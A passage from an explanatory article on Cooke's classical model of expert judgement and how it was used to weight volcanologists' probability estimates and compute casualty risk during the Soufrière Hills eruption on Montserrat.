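|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.0020 |
| Weight | 99.6% | 0.4% |

A's calibration score is about 460 times B's, so doubling B's information score would still leave B's weight far below A's. Halving a range adds only about 0.6 to the information score. B would have to halve every range about 400 times to match A's weight, even if the narrower ranges still contained as many correct answers. Information scores within a panel seldom differ by more than a factor of three, so they matter mainly when experts are about equally well calibrated.

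Cooke wanted this imbalance because, under many other scores, an expert can make up for being wrong by being precise. One of his examples uses the continuous ranked probability score, which researchers have applied to COVID-19 forecasts. Suppose the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecaster who thinks they lie between 0 and 0.7 rules out 30% of what will happen, and one who thinks they lie between 0.3 and 0.7 rules out 60%. Both have an expected score of 0.197.

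To answer a target question, the analyst takes the weighted average of the experts' distributions. For any value x, the analyst multiplies each expert's probability that the answer is at most x by that expert's weight, then adds the results. Suppose the question is how many more months a dome will grow. A gives quantiles of 10, 20 and 40, and B gives 30, 35 and 50. A's probability that growth stops within 30 months is 72.5%, halfway between 50% and 95%, because 30 is halfway between 20 and 40. B's is 5%. The weights above give a pooled probability of 72%, while equal weights would give 39%.

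Averaging the experts' quantiles would be simpler, but it can hide disagreement. If one expert's range is 10 to 20 and another's is 40 to 50, the average is 25 to 35, which both consider unlikely. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, tested harmonic weighting, which is equivalent to averaging quantiles, on 33 studies, and the result had a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 of them. Multiplying the distributions together lets one expert rule out a value for the whole group by giving it zero probability.

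### Choosing the cut-off

The weighted combination is itself a set of distributions, so the analyst can score it on the seed questions as though it were another expert. The analyst uses the scores of this "synthetic decision maker" to choose the cut-off, α. This involves trying each expert's calibration score as α, dropping everyone below it, pooling the rest and calculating the pool's calibration and information scores. The analyst then chooses the cut-off that gives the highest product of these two scores. Because the analyst uses the same seed questions to set the weights and score the pool, the result overstates the pool's performance, and a fair test requires other questions.

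Optimising the cut-off usually leaves most of the weight with one or two people. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated panels of eight experts and found that the optimised weights were about as concentrated as if 1.2 to 1.5 experts had shared them equally. On new questions, these pools did little or no better than equal weights, whereas performance weights without a cut-off did clearly better. Cooke says that experts with zero weight are not rejected, because a smaller group already captures what they contributed. That may be true when they agree with the others, but if the only expert who takes an unusual danger seriously gets zero weight, the result leaves out that expert's view.

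The people who commission a study often object to concentrating the weight on a few experts. For a 2004 study of erosion inside British dams, Aspinall and a colleague agreed with the study's owners to cap the highest weight at 100 times the lowest. They also ran versions in which at least six of the eleven experts kept some weight. The results were not dramatically different, though a few answers changed noticeably.

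### The calibration power

The analyst multiplies 2N × I(s, p) by the calibration power, a number between 0 and 1, before looking up the chi-squared probability. This has the same effect as using fewer seed questions while keeping the observed shares. With a power of one third, A's statistic falls from 0.89 to 0.30 and A's calibration score rises from 0.83 to 0.96. B's statistic falls from 15.0 to 5.0 and B's score rises from 0.0018 to 0.17. The ratio of their scores drops from about 460 to about 6, and A's weight drops from 99.6% to 74%. This change alone lowers the pooled probability that the dome stops growing within 30 months from 72% to 55%.

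One reason to reduce the power is that calibration scores fall as the number of seed questions grows. Shares of (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) score 0.83 on ten questions, but only 0.03 on 100 and 0.0005 on 200. With enough questions, every imperfectly calibrated expert scores near zero. Early versions of the software could not distinguish scores below 0.0001, so calibration would have stopped affecting the weights once all scores fell below that level.

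Calleo gives a better reason, which is that the chi-squared calculation assumes the true answers fall into the intervals independently, but seed questions often share a cause. If eight of them ask about terrorist attacks in different regions in the same year, one unexpected worldwide surge will push many answers above the experts' ranges, and an expert may score very badly for missing a single development. In Calleo's simulations with strongly related questions, 14% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05 on ten questions, and 68% on 100. If the scores were valid, only 5% would.

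Calleo showed that, to a first approximation, the right correction amounts to reducing the power. The power should equal the number of independent questions that would carry the same information, divided by the actual number of questions. In three real studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as about 11 to 13 independent ones, which implies a power between a half and three quarters. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed model of how the questions are related.

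A power of one third makes ten questions count as little more than three. Even under the strongest dependence that Calleo simulated, ten questions still counted as about six. An analyst who chooses a power that makes them count as fewer than that is probably trying to spread the weights more evenly. That may be sensible, but it is a choice about how much influence each expert should have and has little to do with evidence about the experts.

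### Why honest answers pay in the long run

If weights are a reward, experts may be tempted to misstate their beliefs to earn more weight. A scoring rule is strictly proper if experts maximise their expected score only by stating what they believe. A rule that pays forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to the actual outcome is not proper, because a forecaster who believes rain has a 60% chance would maximise their expected payment by saying 100%.

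Several well-known rules for scoring single questions are strictly proper, but Cooke points out that a rule can reward honesty without rewarding quality. Suppose someone gives heads a probability of one half on each of 100 coin tosses, and the total score depends only on the scores for the individual tosses. The total is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, although 100 heads would show that the probabilities were badly wrong. Cooke therefore scores an expert's answers as a set, by comparing the observed shares with p.

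When there are many questions, experts can expect to score better by stating their quantiles honestly. Honest experts expect the true answers to fall into their intervals in the proportions p. According to their own beliefs, their calibration score is then about equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, with an average of one half, however many questions there are. If they shift or narrow their quantiles, they expect the shares to converge to proportions other than p. The discrepancy I then approaches a fixed positive number, so 2N × I grows in proportion to N and the calibration score approaches zero. The information score can't compensate, because it is bounded.

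Cooke and Aspinall write that this property requires a cut-off. The proof in Cooke's 2016 supplement doesn't seem to need one, since the dishonest expert's score goes to zero without it. The proof shows that a cut-off set in advance does no harm, but it doesn't cover one the analyst picks afterwards to optimise the pool.

The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound. Critics have objected that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, and they are right for a short test. Consider an expert with bell-shaped beliefs who would honestly answer 36, 60 and 84 to questions like the one above. If this expert presents an 80% range as a 90% range on all ten questions, the expected calibration score falls from 0.44 to 0.36, but the information score rises from 0.55 to 0.76. The expected product of the two scores rises by about 12%, so the expert benefits from being slightly overconfident.

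Even in the long run, the rule only checks whether an expert's probabilities are right on average. On ten questions, an expert who knew nothing could give quantiles that were all far too high on one question and all far too low on another. On the other eight, the expert could give huge ranges, with the median far too high on four and far too low on four. The counts would be (1, 4, 4, 1), the best possible result. Only the low information score or an alert analyst would reveal the trick.

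### Equal, global and item weights

An analyst can also ignore the scores and give every expert the same weight. Nobody then has to defend a ranking, and luck on the seed questions can't distort the result. But an overconfident expert counts as much as a well-calibrated one, and the pooled distributions tend to be wide.

The weights in the table are global weights, so each expert has the same weight on every question. Item weights vary by question because they combine the same calibration score with the expert's information score on that question instead of the average. An expert who knows little about rainfall can give wide ranges on questions about rain and so lose influence on those questions alone. This only works if experts can tell which questions they know less about, and Cooke has anecdotal evidence that they get better at this with training. By default he uses optimised global weights,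 and he switches to item weights if they perform markedly better on the seed questions.

Experts can also weight one another. Aspinall (2013), in *Expert Elicitation*, describes reservoir engineers who did this and also took the seed test. Their peer rankings differed widely from their test rankings, so their reputations were a poor guide to how they scored.

### Delphi and consensus meetings

In other methods, the experts work towards agreement. In the Delphi method, which dates from the early 1950s, they answer separately and usually anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own, often over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior figure to dominate. Early Delphi studies collected only best guesses, not quantiles. The method also does not test whether experts who keep their answers are better judges than those who change them.

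*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes one well-developed form of consensus meeting, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF). A facilitator trains the experts in probability and asks about their evidence and interests. Each expert writes down a distribution, then the group compares them and discusses the differences. Finally, the experts agree on a distribution that a rational, impartial observer of the discussion would hold, which is easier than giving up their own opinions.

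Users of the classical model seek a different kind of agreement, which they call rational consensus. The participants accept a method for combining their judgements before they know the result, and they need not adopt that result as a personal belief. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, allow for discussion beforehand to clear up ambiguities, but the experts answer individually. This avoids the pressure to conform but also removes a chance to catch mistakes.

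Williams and colleagues compared the classical model with SHELF, using three specialists in motor neurone disease and ten seed questions. For each question, they calculated the classical weights from the other nine. The classical model had the most accurate medians, while SHELF did better on two measures of the whole distribution. The comparison was somewhat biased towards SHELF, because the specialists had already answered the same questions alone and got a second attempt in the SHELF meeting. Three experts are also too few to show which method is better.

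The study does show that discussion can catch possible misunderstandings. On the four questions about the number of cases per 100,000 people, one specialist's answers were far from the others', possibly because the scale was unfamiliar. The views came closer together in the meeting, whereas the classical model gave that specialist a weight of zero.

### From seed questions to target questions

The classical model rests on the assumption that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions. A panel's ranking can depend on a handful of seed questions. When Williams and colleagues left out the four questions on the unfamiliar scale, the specialist whose weight had been zero received 45%, the largest share of the three. The formulas printed in their paper differ from Cooke's, so standard software might give different figures.

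Hanea and Nane rank seed questions by how closely they resemble the target questions. The best are predictions in the same field whose answers will be known soon after the elicitation. If the target is the share of unvaccinated children in Europe in 2030, the experts could estimate recent shares a month before the official report comes out. Past facts from the same field, or predictions from a neighbouring one, are reasonable substitutes. Past facts from a neighbouring field are a last resort. Hanea and Nane acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how well experts extrapolate from one field to another.

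They also want seed questions to have exactly the same form as the target questions, because skill at one kind of judgement may not carry over to another. In two studies they cite, experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

This requirement is impossible to meet for some of the most important targets. The chance of a major collapse within six months is the probability of a single event. An expert can give quantiles for that probability, but nobody will ever observe its true value, only whether the dome collapsed. Seed questions therefore cannot directly test those quantiles, although they can test what the expert knows about collapses and how well calibrated the expert's ranges are for measurable quantities.

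## How the scientists at Montserrat were questioned and weighted

The scientists at Montserrat held their first elicitations in August and September 1995, within weeks of the first steam explosions. They had to write a small set of seed questions in a hurry. Aspinall describes two of them. One asked what percentage of deaths worldwide pyroclastic flows had caused, and the other asked for the approximate published cost of a well-known evacuation.

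Few volcanologists would have known either figure by heart, but someone with only a rough idea of the death toll could still do well by giving a range wide enough to reflect their uncertainty. According to Aspinall, the aim was to test how people reasoned about hazards rather than how much science they knew. Sparks and Aspinall explain that they wanted to give more weight to people with good judgement in a crisis, who may not be the best scholars.

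Such questions may not have identified those people well. The question about deaths was only a reasonable substitute for a prediction in Hanea and Nane's ranking. The question about the cost of an evacuation was closer to their last resort, because it has as much to do with economics as with volcanology.

The original set of questions stayed in use for nearly ten years, which put everyone on the same scale but gave newcomers time to hear the answers from colleagues. Better questions became available as the eruption went on. For example, the observatory was measuring the volume of the dome every week to every month, so the scientists could have predicted the next measurement and been scored soon afterwards.

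### The spread of the weights

More than 70 scientists and technicians worked at the observatory in those years, and nearly all of them took the test. They included local technical staff, who often had more direct experience of the eruption than visiting scientists did. Aspinall thinks that in a traditional hierarchy, the views of technical staff and junior scientists would have been ignored. The classical model could give a technician who did well on the test more weight than a visiting professor.

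With the calibration power at its full value of 1, the highest weight was 48,000 times the lowest. On a ten-question test, a gap that large would separate the best possible result from that of someone whose 90% ranges missed about seven of the answers.

Aspinall also calculated the weights at lower settings of the power, which make the test count as though it had fewer questions. Halving the power reduces the ratio to roughly its square root, and cutting the power to a third reduces it to roughly its cube root. The last column of the table shows how this can change the result for a hypothetical panel of two people, one with the highest weight and one with the lowest. The first gives an explosion a 1% chance, and the second gives it 50%.

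| Calibration power | Highest weight to lowest | Pooled chance of an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48,000 to 1 | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 174 to 1 | 1.3% |
| 0.33 | 27 to 1 | 2.8% |

Aspinall (2005), in *Performance-based expert judgement*, told a workshop on earthquake engineering that the analysts in the volcano work typically chose a low power to limit the range of weights. The people who commissioned the work at Montserrat doubted that the test was valid for their problem, and Aspinall found that such clients were more willing to accept a panel whose weights were closer together. This reason for choosing a low power concerns trust in the method, and it would apply even if the seed questions were statistically independent.

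Lowering the power made the pooled distribution cover more of the extreme answers, so it became less precise and its information score fell. Its calibration score stayed almost the same, so the extra width brought no measurable benefit on the seed questions. Aspinall argues that the wider distribution conservatively represents the scientific uncertainty within the group. That argument is good if the seed questions were a poor guide to people's judgement, since low scorers may then have been right about the volcano. Otherwise, the analysts were adding noise. A wider range isn't automatically safer either, because overestimating a danger can keep people in shelters unnecessarily.

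### The elicitation of March 1997

In March 1997 the observatory reviewed the eruption for the governments of Montserrat and the United Kingdom. Scientists met at Bristol University and then on the island. Fifteen people took part in an elicitation, five of them in the UK and ten on the observatory's staff.

The scientists gave the eruption a mean duration of 2.4 years, with an upper end of about 50 years because some dome eruptions last for decades. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory did not say whether the 2.4 years ran from the start of the eruption or from March 1997, but it probably meant from March 1997. The dome had been growing for about 16 months by then, so another 2.4 years would make nearly four in total, and the observatory compared a total of four years with earlier crises on the island and the average dome eruption.

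Calling 2.4 years the "mean" is also puzzling, because a 5% chance of the eruption lasting more than 50 years would alone add at least 2.5 years to the mean. The figure may have been an average of the experts' central estimates, or the 50 years may have been one person's upper limit. In the first case, an official who planned on 2.4 years as the average of all the possibilities would have been too optimistic. The observatory did warn readers not to take the number literally as a prediction.

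The group also considered Galway's Wall, part of the crater rim on the south side of the dome. It had begun to crumble in October 1996, and the scientists feared that it might fail suddenly and release a sideways blast, so in November they estimated the probability of this. By March much of the wall had crumbled slowly, as they had thought most likely, and they gave a catastrophic failure a much lower probability. The elicitation was useful here as a record of how opinion changed with the evidence.

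The scientists' answers about explosions varied widely. The observatory attributed this partly to real uncertainty about what causes explosions and partly to "teething problems" with the method. Nobody had used the method in a volcanic crisis before, and the observatory told the two governments to regard it as experimental. The results were only part of what the chief scientist on duty used to advise the authorities.

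### The meeting of December 1997

The Risk Assessment Panel's first assessment, in December 1997, was more ambitious. Volcanologists from the Caribbean, Britain and the United States met early that month to agree on the evidence and supply the probabilities for a full risk calculation.

The scientists began each topic with an open discussion, so that everyone would answer with the same information. Before estimating how long the eruption would last, for example, they reviewed the durations of other dome eruptions and the volumes of the volcano's own prehistoric ones. Small groups prepared the specialised topics. A seismologist considered how likely large earthquakes were in the Caribbean and how one might affect the volcano, and the other scientists then examined the conclusions.

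After the discussion, the participants answered individually. The facilitators did not press them to agree. The facilitators then entered the answers into software that weighted each person by their performance on the seed test and pooled the distributions.

When the answers were far apart, the group could debate the question again and repeat the elicitation. The second debate might reveal that someone had misread the question or overlooked evidence. It might also harden people's opinions, in which case the disagreement remained in the pooled distribution. The group did not have time to do this for every question, and settled some of the difficult ones in the traditional way, by discussion. The published assessment therefore mixed weighted probabilities with conclusions reached by discussion.

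This procedure let the scientists correct one another's mistakes, as a consensus meeting would, without requiring them to agree on a figure. But as in such a meeting, a persuasive speaker could mislead the whole room before the vote. Every answer would then contain the same error, and no choice of weights could remove it.

As far as time allowed, the facilitators split difficult questions into parts. Sparks and Aspinall describe how the panel later did this for the lower Belham Valley, where people were living in 2002. Few people could sensibly estimate in one go the chance that a pyroclastic flow would get there within six months. The panel considered several simpler questions:

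- whether the dome would start growing towards the northwest
- how often a change of direction set off a collapse of at least 3 million cubic metres
- whether heavy rain might trigger a collapse on that side
- whether the eruption might stop, or a large collapse elsewhere remove the threat

The scientists had different evidence for each part. New lobes tended to avoid directions blocked by older, stalled lobes, and all the rain-triggered collapses had gone east. Splitting the question also made their reasoning easier to check. An expert who gives a 30% chance of growth to the northwest, and a 20% chance that this growth will lead to a large collapse, implies a 6% chance of a large collapse by that route. If 6% seems far too high or low, the expert has to reconsider one of the parts.

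For hazards that a numerical model covered, such as ash fall and pyroclastic flows, the December group also had a rule that the experts would judge only the uncertainty in the model's inputs. For ash, they could estimate how likely an explosion of a given size was, while the model calculated how much ash would land on a particular village. This made good use of both the experts and the models, since the models were strongest where the experts had least to add. But if a model left something out, as the flow models did with surges, careful estimates of its inputs could not correct for the omission.

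The panel and its successor, the Scientific Advisory Committee, made quantitative assessments in a consistent way for more than 17 years, from 1997 to 2014, by Aspinall and Wadge's count.

### The probability of an unprecedented explosion

The hardest question in December 1997 concerned an explosion 100 times as intense as the largest so far, in September 1996, with 250 times as much erupted material. The 1996 explosion had produced about 3 million cubic metres, so this one would produce about three-quarters of a cubic kilometre, more than the volcano had typically erupted in an entire prehistoric episode of dome building. The height of an eruption column increases with the fourth root of the eruption's intensity, so the ash would rise about 40 km instead of 13.

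Nothing like this had ever happened on Montserrat, as far as geologists could tell, so the scientists looked at other volcanoes. Worldwide, about one eruption of this size occurs every 25 years, and there are about 1,500 volcanoes, so an average volcano has one every 37,500 years. But Soufrière Hills was already erupting. If only 50 of the 1,500 volcanoes are active in a typical year, and all eruptions this large come from those, the chance for an active volcano is 1 in 1,250 a year, which is 30 times higher. The global record could support either figure, depending on which volcanoes count as comparable.

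The regional record suggested a lower probability. Very few eruptions in the Caribbean had reached this size in the past 30,000 years, and all had come from the two largest volcanoes, on Dominica and St Lucia. Unlike Soufrière Hills, both had a long history of large explosions.

Montserrat's own record put only a loose limit on the chance of a huge explosion during an eruption, which is what officials needed to know. If such explosions had occurred at random once every 10,000 years on average, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none in 30,000 years, so a much higher rate is implausible. But the scientists knew of only five major prehistoric eruptions. Even if each had carried a 45% chance of a huge explosion, there would still be a 5% chance that all five would pass without one.

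Physical arguments therefore had a large influence. Many in the group thought of Soufrière Hills as a fairly small system whose magma was flowing freely to the surface. The magma's high crystal content also made a large, sustained explosion seem unlikely, and its pumice was 30 to 60% denser than is typical of such explosions. Very large explosions usually come in the first days or weeks of an eruption, and this eruption was more than two years old.

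None of these arguments was conclusive. Lascar's 1993 explosion came late in the life of its dome, but it was much less violent than the explosion the scientists were considering. They thought that stiff magma and a narrow conduit might make a huge explosion impossible at Montserrat, but they did not know the magma's viscosity or the conduit's width well enough to be sure.

None of the scientists gave a very large eruption a probability of zero. Every volcano's first such eruption is unprecedented there, and they all recognised how incomplete their understanding was. They could not calculate a rate from past events because none had been recorded at this volcano, but they could still use a probability to express how implausible they found one. An answer of zero would also have been impossible to revise, because under the rules of probability no later evidence can raise it.

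The pooled answer to such a question can depend heavily on one expert, though. Suppose nine experts out of ten say 1 in 100,000, the tenth says 1 in 100, and all have equal weight. The average is about 1 in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from the tenth expert. The seed test does little to show how much weight that expert deserves, because a handful of questions can't show whether someone who says 1 in 100,000 should have said 1 in 1,000. It is safer to read the result as a measure of how seriously the group took the possibility than as an estimate of how often such explosions happen.

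### Objections and replies

Aspinall reports that all the volcanologists involved received the method favourably. Donovan, Oppenheimer and Bravo (2012) give a more mixed account in *The use of belief-based probabilistic methods in volcanology*, which draws on a global survey of volcanologists and on detailed interviews and other qualitative evidence from Montserrat. They found that many volcanologists were open to such methods but that some concerns remained. The concerns were similar to those in earthquake research, where scientists have long argued over whether to calculate probabilities or plan for specific scenarios.

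Aspinall himself considers it a major drawback that many scientists are unfamiliar with subjective probability, which treats a probability as a degree of belief. Donovan, Eiser and Sparks (2017), in *Expert opinion and probabilistic volcanic risk assessment*, show how serious this can be. In 2011 they asked scientists at volcano observatories for the chance of a major eruption at their own volcano within 3, 30 and 300 years. They also asked how many years it would take for the chance of an eruption to reach at least 50:50, and how many for an eruption to be certain. Of 70 respondents, 71% gave inconsistent answers. For example, someone who gives a 1 in 10 chance of an eruption within 30 years cannot consistently give a 50:50 chance within 20. Some respondents were uncomfortable giving any number.

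These scientists filled in a questionnaire without a facilitator or a group discussion. At Montserrat, contradictory answers could prompt another round, and Aspinall regards such answers as a useful sign that people have misunderstood a question or are reasoning from different evidence. The survey therefore supports using a skilled facilitator more than it supports abandoning elicitation, though Aspinall admits that a facilitator is hard to find in the middle of a crisis. The seed test cannot replace a facilitator, because people who give good ranges for known quantities may still contradict themselves about the probability of an event.

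Another objection is that questions about death tolls and evacuation costs test general knowledge, which may have little to do with forecasting a volcano. Aspinall concedes that the scores are harder to justify in volcanology than in a field like meteorology, where forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of days. Donovan and colleagues point out that volcanologists mostly face single events with no record of how often they occur, and cite research in which people's knowledge of a subject did not correlate with their calibration. This supports testing calibration separately from expertise, but it does not show that calibration on one kind of question carries over to another.

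Aspinall replies that the analysts can limit the influence of the scores until the people who commissioned the study find the weights acceptable. This reduces the harm from bad seed questions, but it does not show that the questions were good. It also gives up part of the method's main advantage over equal weights.

A pooled percentage doesn't show the reasoning behind it. Two experts may both give a 5% chance of a large collapse, one because the dome looks stable and the other because the lava supply seems to be failing. If the lava supply picks up, only the second expert has reason to change the answer, but the percentage doesn't show that. Defenders of the method reply that it leaves a better record than an ordinary meeting, because anyone can look up what each person answered, how the analysts weighted it and how they treated each uncertainty. Splitting a question into steps also shows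 where the experts disagree. A later panel would still need notes of the discussion, because the answers don't include the arguments for them.

An exchange in the *Bulletin of Volcanology* addressed whether all this makes the advice objective. Donovan, Oppenheimer and Bravo had written an article about how volcanologists produce knowledge and advice. Aspinall (2012) responded in *Comment on "Social studies of volcanology"*, stressing that scientists need to be able to account for their assessments at a time when people are quick to sue. In *Reply to comment from W.P. Aspinall on "Social studies of volcanology"*, Donovan, Oppenheimer and Bravo largely agreed, accepting that Cooke's method increases objectivity, quantifies at least some of the uncertainty and makes assessments easier to trace.

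They nevertheless maintained that the method is subjective in its view of knowledge, its psychology and its use of probability. They considered some subjectivity valuable because it lets experts use intuition and practical experience that would not fit into a model. They also rejected the idea that a more subjective method must be less objective.

The two sides disagree less about how to run an elicitation than about how to describe it. Donovan and her colleagues describe it better, because the calculation is reproducible but depends on someone's choice of panel, seed questions and calibration power, which no formula settles. At Montserrat, the choice of power alone could change the ratio between the highest and lowest weights from 48,000 to 27, so two competent analysts could start with identical answers and report different probabilities. Analysts could address this fairly easily by publishing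 the results at several settings, so that officials could see whether the choice affected their decision.

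## How model results and judgements were combined into casualty risk

By December 1997 the scientists at Montserrat had models that could trace ash or a pyroclastic flow for a specified event, and weighted probabilities for the events themselves. Officials needed to know how likely people were to die. *Risk assessment at the Soufrière Hills volcano, Montserrat* (Aspinall, Sparks and Wadge, 2009) describes how the panel combined the models and probabilities. The panel put the probabilities on an event tree, then combined all the hazards by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their uncertainty distributions.

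### The event tree

An event tree starts from the present state of the volcano and forks wherever events could go more than one way. Each branch has a conditional probability, the probability of that event given everything earlier on the path. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its end. If the branches at each fork exclude one another and cover every possibility, the probabilities of all the paths add up to one. The analyst can then add the probabilities of all the paths that bring a flow into a particular village, without counting anything twice, to get the probability that a flow reaches it.

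A fork is worth drawing if its branches would endanger different people, or if the scientists have different evidence for each branch. The direction of a collapse meets both conditions. Too many forks can distort the result. An expert who thinks an outcome is very likely might give a probability of 0.8 at each of five forks leading to it, but multiplying these gives only 0.33.

Aspinall reproduces a simplified tree with probabilities from three rounds of elicitation early in the eruption. In August and September 1995, the scientists were asking whether magma was causing the unrest, and whether it would first emerge as a dome or in an explosion. By the second round, on 30 March 1996, a dome was growing, which settled the earlier forks in the tree. The scientists now had to forecast what the dome would do.

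In the third round, on 27 August 1996, the experts gave continued dome growth a probability of 0.92 over the next six months and an explosive eruption 0.08. Within the dome-growth branch, they gave 0.6 to pyroclastic flows that stayed in the Tar River valley, east of the dome, so that path had an overall probability of 0.92 × 0.6, or 0.55. Within the explosive branch, they gave 0.04 to an explosion set off by the collapse of part of the volcano itself, or about 0.003 overall.

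The explosion came three weeks later. Its forecast odds were about one in twelve, so the explosion alone does not discredit the forecast. The scientists still needed a new tree, because the old one started from a volcano that had not yet exploded.

Later trees were much larger. Lumivero (2022), which sells risk analysis software, says Aspinall's typical tree for Montserrat had up to 200 branches, with probability distributions instead of single figures where needed. But Aspinall and Wadge report that the Scientific Advisory Committee usually elicited probabilities for only 10 to 30 scenarios because the process was burdensome.

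### From the tree to one person's risk

Aspinall (2013), in *Expert Elicitation Case Histories*, gives the usual form of a forecast question, in which experts state the probability that an event will happen within the next year, "GIVEN current conditions". Suppose the event is a collapse of at least 3 million cubic metres, and the pooled distribution for its probability has a median of 0.2. To turn this into a risk of death, the analyst needs several more inputs. All the values in this table are invented, for an imaginary village.

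| Input | Main source | Median |
|---|---|---|
| A large collapse happens within a year | Judgement | 0.2 |
| The collapse heads towards the village | Judgement, guided by records of earlier collapses | 0.01 |
| The flow runs far enough to reach the village | Physics, in a flow model fitted to past flows | 0.5 |
| A given resident is there at the time | Records, such as a census and working hours | 0.67 |
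| The flow kills a resident who is there | Records of past eruptions | 0.9 |

The product of these medians is 0.0006, or about 1 in 1,700. If the analyst knew every input exactly, this would be the resident's individual risk per annum, the probability that within a year the volcano kills a person who lives or works in a given area.

However, the experts are uncertain about the inputs. Suppose their pooled 5% and 95% quantiles for the direction of the collapse are 0.001 and 0.1. In each run of the Monte Carlo simulation, the computer draws a value for each input from that input's distribution, multiplies the values and stores the result. After thousands of runs, the analyst takes the mean of the stored results as the individual risk. Aspinall built this calculation for Montserrat in a spreadsheet.

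The mean is higher than 1 in 1,700 because the distribution for direction is skewed. The 95% quantile is 0.09 above the median, while the 5% quantile is only 0.009 below it, so high draws raise the average far more than low draws reduce it. If the distribution is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, its mean is about 0.026. If the other inputs have symmetric distributions and all the inputs are independent, the mean risk is 0.0016, or about 1 in 630, which is 2.6 times the product of the medians.

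The mean is the right estimate of the resident's chance of dying, because it weights each possible value by its probability. Multiplying the experts' median estimates would make the village look much safer than they believe it is. Real elicited distributions can be even more skewed. *Marginal distributions for probability of eruption*, a table from an elicited model of the 1975–77 unrest on Guadeloupe, gives a mean chance of eruption of about 1.3% and a median of about 0.3% when instruments detect no activity.

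The Belham Valley assessment of 2002 also combined physics, judgement and records. Sparks and Aspinall took a lethality of 90% from historical data, while Aspinall's later chapter gives a figure close to 100%. Moving from 90% to 100% raises the calculated risk by only a ninth. The uncertainty about direction has a much larger effect in the invented village.

Physics, records and judgement are not as separate as they appear in the table. Donovan and Oppenheimer (2015), in *Modelling risk and risking models*, argue that a model can require a great deal of judgement about its inputs and about what it should represent, and that scientists may disagree about both. The flow models at Montserrat required such judgement, since modellers chose which past flows to fit and left out surges. An official who saw "physics" beside a number might therefore trust it too much.

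### The risk of many deaths at once

Individual risk does not show whether people would die separately or together. Suppose 100 villagers each face a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. If their deaths were independent, a year with 50 or more deaths would be practically impossible. If the only threat were a single flow that would kill them all, such a year would have a probability of 1 in 1,000. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 a year in both cases.

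An F-N curve, which plots the probability of N or more deaths in a given period against N, shows the difference. Analysts can calculate it from the same simulation, using census data on the population of each area. In each run, they calculate how many people each path through the tree would kill and how likely that path is. For every N, they then add up the probabilities of the paths that kill at least N people. Sparks and Aspinall published the mean of the curves from thousands of such runs.

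Here is an invented island with three dangerous events, which for simplicity cannot happen in the same year.

| Event | Chance in a year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A flow catches workers near the volcano | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| A flow enters a village | 1 in 1,000 | 80 |
| A huge explosion | 1 in 100,000 | 500 |

The probability of at least one death is slightly more than 1 in 50, and so is the probability of at least two. At three deaths the curve drops to about 1 in 1,000 and stays there until 80 deaths. It then drops to 1 in 100,000 and stays there until 500. In a real assessment the death tolls are uncertain too, which smooths these steps into humps.

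Aspinall and Wadge contrast such curves with those for industrial risks, which are typically close to straight lines. An erupting volcano can kill people in several ways, each with its own reach and probability, which they say makes decisions about public safety much harder. To see why, suppose officials on the invented island would tolerate a probability of at most 0.05/N for N or more deaths. The curve meets this standard at 2 deaths, where the limit is 0.025, and at 500, where it is 0.0001. At 80 deaths, however, the limit is about 0.0006 and the probability is 0.001, so whether the island seems safe enough depends on which part of the curve officials look at.

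The curve also gives the expected number of deaths a year, which is the sum of its heights at N = 1, 2, 3 and so on. On the invented island this is 0.125. The village accounts for 0.08 of the 0.125, although the accident to the workers is 20 times as likely.

The early curves for Montserrat usually covered six months. They included pyroclastic flows, surges, ash fall and rocks thrown out by explosions, each with its own lethality, but left out mudflows.

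### A network with hidden causes

The event tree was awkward to use once the lava had stopped. Scientists then needed to know whether the volcano was still building towards an eruption, but they could observe only possible effects of this, such as gas and swelling ground.

A Bayesian network is designed for this kind of problem. It is a diagram in which arrows usually run from causes to effects, with a table of conditional probabilities for each link. Experts judge how likely an effect would be if a certain cause were present. The analyst then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the observed effect to the cause:

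P(cause | effect) = P(cause) × P(effect | cause) / P(effect)

Sheldrake, Aspinall and colleagues built such a network for Soufrière Hills in *Understanding causality and uncertainty in volcanic observations* (2017). In October 2013, more than three years after the last lava emerged, they questioned ten experts from the observatory and the Scientific Advisory Committee. They weighted the answers with the classical model and used them to fill in the network's tables.

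One of the network's two hidden states is the volcano's long-term regime. In a persistent regime, a volcano spends roughly as much time erupting as resting, as Soufrière Hills had since 1995. In an episodic regime, eruptions are far shorter than the rests between them, as they were at Soufrière Hills in the centuries before 1995. The experts judged the regime from how much gas the volcano had released since February 2010 and whether its eruptions had been escalating, holding steady or diminishing. The regime determines the starting probabilities for the next eruption.

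The other hidden state is whether anything in the shallow magma system was making an eruption more likely. Fresh magma might be arriving, for instance, or gas might be separating from magma as it crystallised. Sheldrake and colleagues left the process unspecified so that the experts did not have to agree on one. The experts inferred the probability of this state from each of three monitoring signals: sulphur dioxide, earthquakes, and ground movement measured by GPS. The analysts then averaged these probabilities, giving more weight to signals whose meaning was less uncertain. Gas received 0.41, ground movement 0.38 and earthquakes 0.21.

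They then updated the starting probabilities for each period using the odds form of Bayes' rule. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen.

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | eruption in that period) / P(evidence | no eruption in that period)

| Next eruption | Before monitoring signals | After monitoring signals |
|---|---|---|
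| Within 1 year | 38% | 32% |
| In 1 to 5 years | 38% | 35% |
| In 5 to 30 years | 15% | 20% |
| After 30 years or more | 9% | 13% |

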